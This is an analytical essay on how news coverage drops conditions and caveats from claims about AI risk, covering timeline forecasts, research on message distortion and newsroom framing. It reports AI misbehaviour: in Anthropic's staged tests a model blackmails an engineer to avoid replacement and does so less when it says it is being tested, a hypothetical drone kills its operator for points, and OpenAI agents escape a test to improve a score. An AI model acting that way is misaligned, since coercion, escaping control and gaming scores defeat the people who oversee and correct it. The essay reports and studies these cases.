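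The AI Futures Project complained that reporters had made substantial errors. Several implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Reporters also compared the old mode with new figures based on medians, which made the change look larger than it was. And they took the forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although the group had noted beside it that it used Lifland's more cautious settings. A reader who compared 2027 with the "closer to 2034" for superintelligence in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* would infer a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half. The group admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

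Some of the coverage was more careful. eWeek told readers that 2027 had never been a certainty, but wrongly called it a "central estimate". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) says that the scenario predicted disaster from "uncontrolled development" of AI, which preserves some of the condition. But its headline calls Kokotajlo's forecast a "deadline", which implies that superintelligence was due by a set date.

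The forecasters can't use the condition as an excuse here, because nobody deliberately slowed AI down in 2025. Progress was slower than they expected, and they revised their numbers, as forecasters should. Marcus can fairly count the error against them, but as a modest one in a very uncertain estimate.

### What happened to the condition in November 2026

The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced a much sharper change. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the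 speed-up. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that the world was therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human research team, to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

This condition matters because the same post urges AI companies to pause, with an international agreement to follow, which could prevent the outcome it forecasts. If no such AI arrives by the end of 2027, the forecast will be wrong if companies carried on at full speed, but untested if they paused. If they slowed down only a little, people would probably disagree about what counts as "substantial".

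The headlines dropped the condition, as the forecasters' own title already had. That title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no "if" or "may". The press headlines were more cautious because they presented the outcome as only possible. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a report for the military news site Defense One, has a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", though neither the headline nor the line beneath it includes the condition. The headline of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) likewise omits the condition and has the superhuman AI researcher possibly coming next year. The article then states the condition in full and warns readers that METR's 80% is a subjective guess.

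A subtitle has room for a condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses the same METR report under the subtitle "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that timelines get longer if AI companies or governments act together to slow progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. His worry seems reasonable, given how earlier claims about 2027 were reported.

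### A thought experiment and a stress test

Sometimes the reported event never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator could forbid a strike, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give orders. Hamilton described this as something "we" had trained in simulation. The society published his account, and at the start of June *Vice* and many other outlets reported that a drone had killed its operator in a simulated test.

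The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that they wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Journalists could have called the Air Force before publishing, but they do not deserve most of the blame, because Hamilton himself had presented the hypothetical as a real test. The retraction meant the story was no longer evidence, but it did not refute the story's reasoning. Researchers had already seen simpler AI systems find absurd ways to collect points, and the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were also trying to get a better score.

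Anthropic's blackmail tests are harder to judge, because they did take place. In May 2025 the company published a long safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Testers had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to expose the affair, doing so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement would share its values. Anthropic explained in the report that the testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had them.

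Anthropic was therefore making a conditional claim, that a model will often resort to blackmail if it is put in this kind of situation. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", has an "if" but leaves out the affair, the fictional company and the lack of alternatives. TechCrunch wrote that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", which sounds as if Anthropic's own engineers had been threatened. Both articles described the fictional set-up further down. The Week mentions that the emails were fictitious, but then says that the model tried to blackmail "the engineer" when asked to suggest a next step, without explaining how few options it had.

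Critics of the tests say that the set-up was so contrived that the result means little. They argue that a model trained on thousands of thrillers may use an email about an affair for blackmail simply because the story seems to call for it. *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up study that Anthropic published in June 2025, gives them some support. It acknowledges that putting so many suggestive facts side by side may have worked like Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play must later be fired. It also reports that its researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on scheming AI for relying too heavily on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and describing models as if they had human motives.

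But the follow-up study also contains evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A model's statements about its beliefs are not very reliable, but if it had merely been completing a thriller, recognising the fiction should not have made it blackmail less often. Models from several other companies also used blackmail, so the result wasn't limited to one product.

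The critics of the coverage have a better case than the critics of the tests. The critics of the tests are right that the scenario was artificial, but they mostly object to a claim about everyday behaviour that the headlines suggested and Anthropic's report didn't make. Car crash tests are artificial too, and nobody calls them dishonest, because nobody mistakes their results for an accident rate. Similarly, the 84% result shows that the model's training had not ruled out blackmail, but it doesn't show how often a real office assistant would try it. Anthropic's report explained the set-up clearly, while the headlines left most of it out, even though adding "in staged test" would have told readers that the scenario was artificial.

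## What drops out when a message is shortened and retold

A claim can lose its qualifiers through shortening and retelling long before it reaches a newsroom. Someone who explains a 30-page report to a friend will leave most of it out, and if the friend passes it on, the next listener will get an even shorter version.

### Five words, or a long conversation

The best-known informal theory comes from Raymond Arnold's 2019 LessWrong post *You Get About Five Words*, which argues that anyone who wants to coordinate thousands of people gets about five words. By Arnold's estimate, a speaker talking to one person at 100 words a minute, three hours every working day, can get through about 4.3 million words a year and answer questions along the way. Ten people might read 200,000 words, or a few books. A hundred people won't all read the same books, but they might have several blog posts in common.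 A thousand people will have one post in common at most.

Arnold admits that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", and the last step looks too steep, dropping from a whole blog post to five words as the audience grows from one thousand to a few thousand. The theory is also about how much a crowd can act on together, which is less than its members can read. Many people have presumably read all of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but they share only its title with everyone who has merely heard of it. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was 22 words long.

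One commenter under Arnold's post tries to choose the five words in advance, suggesting "Outside, social distance, wear mask" for Covid and "Default AI destroys all value" for AI. The second example includes a condition, because "default" implies that people could do something else.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, has its own theory of how messages lose content, called the fidelity model. Fidelity means how much of the original content survives transmission. In this model, a channel's fidelity depends on its breadth (how many ideas it can carry), its depth (how much detail), its environment (whether people there are open to changing their minds) and its feedback (whether the speaker can spot a misunderstanding and correct it). A long private conversation does well on all four, unlike a political argument on Twitter,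 which does badly on all of them.

The standard example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. Whether this suits a particular person depends on many things, including who would otherwise take the job and what else the person is good at. Its proponents wrote a journal article and a 100-page thesis about it. The *Washington Post* covered the idea under the headline "Join Wall Street. Save the world." After experiences like this, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, became wary of the mass media and preferred channels such as conferences, because it worried that a garbled version would put off people who might have liked the real one.

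Critics of this policy accept that social media is a poor channel but think that staying away makes things worse. If the people who hold a view don't state it there, others will describe it from second-hand impressions, and newcomers will see the inaccurate version first. This objection seems right for AI risk, which is in the news whether or not careful people take part. If a scientist turns down an interview, the reporter can quote someone else.

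Extra words don't always help, because listeners often replace an unfamiliar view with the nearest one they already know. People on LessWrong call this rounding to the nearest cliché, and it can happen to simple, extreme positions as well as subtle ones. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have no use for people, but someone who has seen *The Terminator* may hear a prediction that machines will come to hate people.

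Groups add to the problem by stressing whatever sets them apart. A campaigner who thinks AI could be catastrophic, but not the systems on sale today, will tend to leave out the second point because hardly anyone disputes it. A listener may then think the warning is about today's chatbots. The meaning of many words also depends on what the listener already believes. An official who already takes AI risk about as seriously as the campaigner would like may hear "take AI risk seriously" as a call for something more drastic.

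### Three qualifiers, four retellings

Modest losses add up quickly when a claim is retold. Suppose a researcher says that, without new regulation, there is a 10% chance that AI kills most people within 30 years. The claim has three qualifiers: a condition, a probability and a time horizon. A colleague summarises it for a press officer, who writes a press release. A reporter turns the release into a story, and a reader tells a friend about it. Suppose each of these four people has an 80% chance of keeping any given qualifier.

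Any given qualifier has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the friend, and there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all three do. The friend hears none of them about 21% of the time, and only one or two in nearly three quarters of cases. Hearing only one or two may be the most misleading outcome, because "a 10% chance that AI kills most people" sounds careful even though the condition and the time horizon are missing.

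The model makes four assumptions that are not quite true: every qualifier is equally likely to survive, losing one doesn't affect the others, nobody restores a lost qualifier, and each person knows only the previous version. If people tend to keep or drop all three qualifiers together, the chance that the whole claim survives rises from 7% towards 41%. If the reporter phones the researcher instead of relying on the press release, only two retellings remain, and the chance is 26%.

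### Retelling in the laboratory

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people retold the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. In each of 15 chains, the first participant spent 18 minutes reading six articles that took differing views of it, then discussed it with a second participant. The second discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the transcripts. In the chain they describe most fully, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen came up again in the next conversation, and three reached the end, all of them distorted.

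Losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, which happens to match the model above. Moussaïd and colleagues also found no significant difference in loss rates between kinds of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. This gives some support to using the same loss rate for all information, although they didn't treat qualifiers as a separate kind.

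Worrying statements survived retelling better than reassuring ones. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many worrying statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. Most participants played up the harms, and those who were more worried about triclosan tended to do so more, though the link was weak. Listeners' opinions then shifted towards the tone of what they had heard. In a computer simulation based on these results, a balanced message passed among worried people came to roughly match their existing level of worry, while one passed among unworried people became reassuring.

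*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared messages about nuclear energy with messages about food additives. Psychologists call nuclear accidents a "dread risk", meaning a hazard that seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Extinction by AI fits that description rather well. The 154 participants formed 14 chains and passed along written messages. The first person in each chain read articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Among the positive and negative statements in the messages, an average of 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. Only the messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain.

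About 36% of statements were lost at each step, regardless of topic. With that rate in the model above, the chance that one qualifier survives four retellings falls from 41% to 17%, and the chance that three qualifiers all survive falls to about one in 200.

The researchers split each chain in two at the sixth position, where one new participant read only the previous message and another also read the original articles. Reading the articles cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20% but did not make the messages significantly less negative. Jagiello and Hills conclude that balanced information does little to reduce this bias. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing than that conclusion, which is shaky because the comparison for nuclear energy had only seven people in each branch, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

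The evidence is mixed on whether fear explains the growing negativity. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a follow-up that used the same triclosan articles, found that stress made people amplify the risk less.

These experiments can't show whether messages degrade because people repeat them or because people shorten them. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two effects. They paid online workers to shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, 250, 125 and finally 64, about the length of a headline. Some workers formed chains in which each saw only the previous summary, while a comparison group shortened the original abstracts directly to each length. The length limits were the same for both groups, so any extra errors in the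 chains came from retelling.

Retelling harmed the conclusion most. Chained summaries got it right about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Minor details survived better. At 64 characters, facts about participants made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains, but only 14% in the direct summaries. A worker who has never seen the abstract can't easily tell which details matter. In one abstract, coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This reversal became harder to follow as the summaries shrank, and the last summary in a chain contradicted the study.

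Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked key phrases separately from facts. As a chain of retellings went on, the remaining phrases became more likely to survive the next step, while the remaining facts became less likely to. This may help explain why "10%" and "2027" have survived so much retelling, since people can repeat a number accurately without knowing what it referred to.

Retelling sometimes helps, though. Workers who received one of the best summaries from the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as people who worked from the jargon-filled original, but they did worse on the conclusion. In the later steps, summaries that reused the abstract's key phrases also lost less than those that paraphrased. Researchers may therefore keep a claim intact better by writing a good short version than by publishing only the long one, especially if the short version states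 the conclusion in words that others can copy.

### From the paper to the press release

Universities do a good deal of the exaggerating of research that scientists often blame on journalists. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the original paper and with any news coverage, 668 stories in all.

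| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study can't prove that reporters copied the exaggeration, since a striking result might tempt a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. Still, reporters work from press releases, so copying is the most likely explanation for gaps this large. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that universities later became more careful about claiming that one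 thing causes another.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether editing press releases would change the news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 drafts, and they randomly chose which ones would get suggested edits that the offices could refuse. One kind of edit made the main claim match the evidence, so that a release about a correlation would say that wine "may" raise the risk of cancer. The other added a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect.

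The randomised comparison found only small differences, mainly because many press offices had already begun writing more cautiously. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final wording. For studies that had found only correlations, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, compared with 34% if it didn't. For headlines, the figures were 56% and 23%. When a release included a separate sentence of caution, only 20% of stories did too, but almost no stories included one otherwise. The press also covered releases with such a sentence slightly more often than releases without one. These comparisons show only correlations, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, but they give no sign that caution reduces coverage.

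The difference between 64% and 20% also contradicts the simple model, which assumes that all qualifiers are equally likely to survive retelling. A word like "may" is part of the claim, whereas an editor can delete a separate caveat without changing the rest. When a researcher gives a p(doom) in one sentence and its condition in the next, the condition is more likely to be lost than if it were in the same sentence.

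### Whether journalists add certainty

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) found that American news stories sounded less certain about scientific findings, on average, than the papers' abstracts did, although many people assume that journalists remove scientists' doubts. They trained a language model on people's ratings of how certain scientific findings sounded, then applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story. The difference remained after they allowed for field, length and readability.

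Researchers have often measured doubt by counting hedges, words such as "may" and "possibly". Pei and Jurgens found only a moderate correlation (0.55) between the number of hedges and how certain a sentence sounded. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses plenty of doubt without containing any word from the usual lists of hedges. Studies that rely on such lists can miss doubt that a reader would notice.

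Journalists may still be partly to blame. Pei and Jurgens suggest that reporters may sound less certain partly because they simplify figures with words like "roughly", which don't indicate how strong the evidence is. Reporters were also more likely to leave out phrases such as "we suspect", in which researchers express their own doubts. Because Pei and Jurgens matched findings by shared words, they probably missed the loosest paraphrases, where reporters could have changed the most.

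Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had people with relevant degrees label about 800 findings alongside the news reports or tweets that described them. The level of certainty changed in 60% of the pairs. It rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in roughly 27%, which suggests little bias in either direction. The raters often disagreed about the same text, so some of these changes are probably noise.

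The change in scope was more consistent. Wührl and colleagues found that 42.5% of news reports made a finding more general and 28.5% made it more specific. The figures for tweets were 67.4% and 16.5%. In one of their examples, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a claim about parents and kids.

Reporters often convey that a claim is uncertain, but they less reliably say exactly which people or circumstances it covers. For example, press headlines about the AI Futures Project's November 2026 timelines update presented superhuman AI in 2027 as only a possibility, but left out the condition about a deliberate slowdown.

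### Summaries written by AI

Chatbots now retell research too. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models produced from scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as too broad if, unlike the original, it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

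ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the texts. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For a set of medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI versions. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting the randomness of a model's output to zero greatly reduced overgeneralisation, but most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

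This test is strict, because it counts "the drug reduces pain" as a broader claim than "the drug reduced pain", even though the first is a passable summary of the second. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so progress in AI won't necessarily fix the problem.

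The models' most common mistake was to replace a quantity with a generic, a statement about a whole category with no number attached. For example, "AI researchers fear extinction" could mean that some, most or all of them do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements, and gives reasons why a model might too readily treat them as true. Developers may train models to treat scientific sources as reliable, but those sources underreport studies that found no effect. A chatbot may then describe a finding more broadly than the scientists behind it would accept.

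A broad interpretation can be reasonable when other research supports it, and DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited related findings or a scientific consensus to justify its ratings. This justification is stronger for a drug tested in dozens of trials than for superintelligence, which nobody has been able to study directly.

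## How newsrooms choose, quote and headline AI risk

Editors usually need an occasion to treat a claim about AI and extinction as news. In 1965 the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed features that make an event more likely to become news, and several of them make nuanced positions less likely to be covered. Editors prefer events that fit their publishing schedule, have one clear meaning, involve famous people and are bad. A danger that may or may not grow over twenty years is hardly an event, so it tends to reach the news when somebody prominent resigns, signs a letter, publishes a book or changes an estimate. Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20%, and a move to 40% would be on front pages, but no editor would run a story saying that his estimate hadn't changed. This also helps explain why modest revisions to the AI Futures Project's dates made headlines.

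### The charge that the press spread panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public debate about technology for two decades, thinks the press went badly wrong after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she describes a flood of doomsday stories. Her examples include *Time*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", and a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up "like the Terminator".

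She also gathered evidence that such stories attract readers. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* said that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on the best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it came out. Journalists gave her other reasons for the gloomy coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, pointed out that congratulating a company holds nobody to account, and Benj Edwards of Ars Technica said that science fiction has primed everyone to expect an AI takeover. Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that reporters quote warnings without mentioning the rationalist and effective altruist movements behind many of them, or the few rich donors who fund those movements.

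A list of alarming headlines can't show how common they were, and for that somebody has to count.

### How much coverage extinction gets

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is one of the largest counts of which AI risks the news covers. It draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, a language model, picked out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk and sorted the harms into categories. Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, legal problems such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%, and existential risk in 7.2%.

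That 7.2% is a share of the articles about harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of everything the researchers downloaded. Their category included extinction as well as loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict.

The count is rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against 1,060 that people had assigned, they judged about 15% of the model's labels plainly wrong. They also could not download nearly three quarters of the articles on their list, many of them behind paywalls, so the sample leans towards free websites.

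Subscription newspapers paid even less attention to human extinction, at least before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. More than half discussed AI's shortcomings. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether a panic followed.

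João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. This period covers part of the supposed panic, including the call for a six-month pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more nuance and less hype than critics of the press had assumed. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but their recurring message was that AI is inevitable, although nobody knows where it will lead. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, accuses journalists of helping the people who want to stop AI.

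These counts are evidence against the claim that extinction flooded the news, at least for the period as a whole. But an average over 34 months can hide a few weeks of intense coverage. If half of the 1,180 articles had come out in May and June 2023, readers would have had some reason to feel bombarded. Counting articles also gives a *Time* cover the same weight as a paragraph near the end of a business story.

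Weiss-Blatt has better evidence that coverage of AI is gloomy in general. She cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. But a gloomy headline may be about students cheating or people losing their jobs, so the study is little help in judging coverage of extinction risk. She may well be right that reporters seldom name the donors, though she gives no count. She also notes that strict AI bills followed the headlines, but this doesn't show that the headlines caused them.

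None of these samples goes beyond October 2024, so they miss Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the escape of OpenAI's agents, the July 2026 statement and a much-discussed resignation that September. Extinction very probably gets a larger share of coverage now, but we can't tell from these older figures how much larger. Some critics now have a different complaint. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the *Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) says that coverage of the debate leaves the public "uncomfortably short on answers".

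### Too weak to trust or too strong to control

Once editors have chosen a subject, they frame it by selecting and stressing some aspects so that readers understand it in a certain way. How they frame AI risk varies with the outlet's politics. In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Outlets near the centre reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

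The contrast is sharper in the United States. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared how American outlets wrote about unsafe or failing AI systems. Left-leaning outlets stressed unreliability, for example that ChatGPT relies on crude guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning outlets stressed dangerous abilities, including the possibility that AI could wipe out humankind or escape its control. Depending on the outlet, readers may conclude that AI is too weak to trust or too strong to control. The case of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test to improve their score suggests that both could be true of the same system.

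This difference in emphasis is based on examples the researchers chose, and they didn't count how often each framing appeared. Right-leaning outlets also supplied only about 6% of the American articles, or roughly 460. Because the same team used the same news database for both studies, the second only weakly confirms the first.

### Whom reporters call

Much of what readers learn about AI comes in the reporter's own words. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) used trained coders to record who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. The articles came from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States and were published in the two years before ChatGPT. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%.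 When the team used software to identify the speakers instead, politicians ranked first with about a third, because the software had also counted people whom the articles only wrote about. Other studies that rely on automated counts may have the same problem.

Reporters did consult companies constantly. In the three American dailies, Vicsek and colleagues found someone from a company or business in 155 of the 208 articles and an activist in only eight. Tone varied greatly with whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion:

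| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Such people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Some of this gap probably reflects the kind of story, since reporters call the company when they cover a product launch and its critics when they investigate a failure. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* still stressed the costs, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

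Powerful organisations can influence coverage before it is written. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation on British coverage of AI as an existential risk, notes that they can choose when and where to meet journalists and what to discuss. AI companies have a further advantage because they hold much of the evidence. Outsiders learned of Claude's blackmail tests from Anthropic and of the escaped agents from OpenAI. Reliance on industry sources can therefore produce alarming news, but it lets companies decide which dangers the public hears about first and how they are first described.

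Reporters and producers also favour confident people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and checking them against what happened, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and qualify their conclusions. Hedgehogs were less accurate, particularly about the distant future, but the media sought them out more.

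A television producer with four minutes to fill wants a guest who says something clear. "About 5%, if someone builds it, though I wouldn't put much weight on the number" is a poor answer for that purpose, so the slot is more likely to go to someone who is sure either that catastrophe is coming or that the whole idea is nonsense.

Tetlock's result shouldn't count against Yudkowsky in particular. Tetlock studied experts' forecasts of events that he could later check, but nobody can score a record of predicting extinction. He also found that hedgehogs, who make more extreme predictions, occasionally get a long shot right when the foxes miss it. A calm person can also be a hedgehog, for instance by insisting that every new technology turns out to be ordinary.

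### When balance misleads

Reporters often handle disagreement by quoting someone from each side. This can mislead readers when the sides are very unequal, a problem critics call false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers. In 53% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. By then scientists overwhelmingly agreed that humans contribute, so the even treatment gave readers a false picture of the science.

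Reporting how many experts take each position may not correct the false impression left by quoting one expert from each side. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), reading a comment from an expert on each side made people worse at telling questions on which experts mostly agreed from those on which they were divided, even when people could also see the counts.

The lesson applies only partly to AI, because AI researchers do disagree about the risk of extinction, as the AI Impacts surveys found. A reporter who quotes one worried researcher and one unworried researcher describes the field fairly well.

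A debate between a guest who is certain of doom and one who is certain of safety leaves out most of the respondents to the 2022 survey, and viewers may conclude that researchers have split into two camps. The survey's mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 14%, so at most 16% of respondents can have answered 90% or more (if more had, the mean would be above 14% even with everyone else at zero). A quarter answered zero, so well over half must have been somewhere in between. It would be more accurate to invite someone who puts the probability at 5% and ask what that person thinks should happen.

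The warning about false balance applies fully to some narrower questions, because they have answers. Whether Anthropic staged its blackmail test and whether the July 2026 statement asked for an immediate slowdown are both matters of record. A reporter who quotes two people disagreeing about such questions, instead of looking up the answers, leaves readers to guess who is right.

### Who writes the headline

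At most newspapers, an editor writes the headline, not the reporter. The editor has perhaps ten words and, online, must also persuade people to click. Rose's *Guardian* article on worst cases collected the views of five people, one of whom wrote about the harm AI already does. Its headline mentioned five ways AI might destroy the world and quoted Yudkowsky: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." The headline kept "might" and "could" and made clear that the article covered several different dangers, but it quoted only the most dramatic of the five views.

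The best evidence on whether negative headlines win more clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website that routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so differences in click rate can be attributed to their wording. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%.

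Those are relative changes. Visitors clicked about 1.5% of the time, so one more negative word added three or four clicks per 10,000 views. Editors who test thousands of headlines may well learn to prefer more negative ones, but the effect is far too small to explain Rose's fivefold gap, which would take about 70 extra negative words at 2.3% a word. Rose was also comparing two different articles, so his readers may have cared more about the subject than the wording.

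Robertson and colleagues also found that words expressing sadness raised the click rate, while words expressing fear lowered it slightly. A headline about extinction is surely frightening, so the study doesn't imply that it would attract more clicks. But the tests date from 2013 to 2015 and were run on Upworthy, a site known for uplifting stories, whose visitors may not have behaved like people reading about AI in the *Financial Times*. The study also measured only clicks, and an editor may choose a frightening headline for other reasons, including a belief that the danger is real.

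Editors could do better. In the study by Adams and colleagues, edited press releases were associated with more cautious headlines and no sign of less coverage, so a newspaper can include an "if" or a "may" without necessarily losing its story.

### Who pays for the reporting

Since late 2025, the argument about coverage has also been about who funds it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, trains fellows for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine. Its *Fellowship* page lists *Time*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review* among past hosts. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts the center's income since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, gave 89% of that, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic,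 gave 8%.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused donors sceptical of AI of paying to "insert" reporters who then amplify the donors' worries. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes a report that OpenAI had privately made a similar complaint to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow. The story had mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) named *Time* and *The Verge* as outlets that did not tell readers about the funding. This time the accusation stressed the donors' ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

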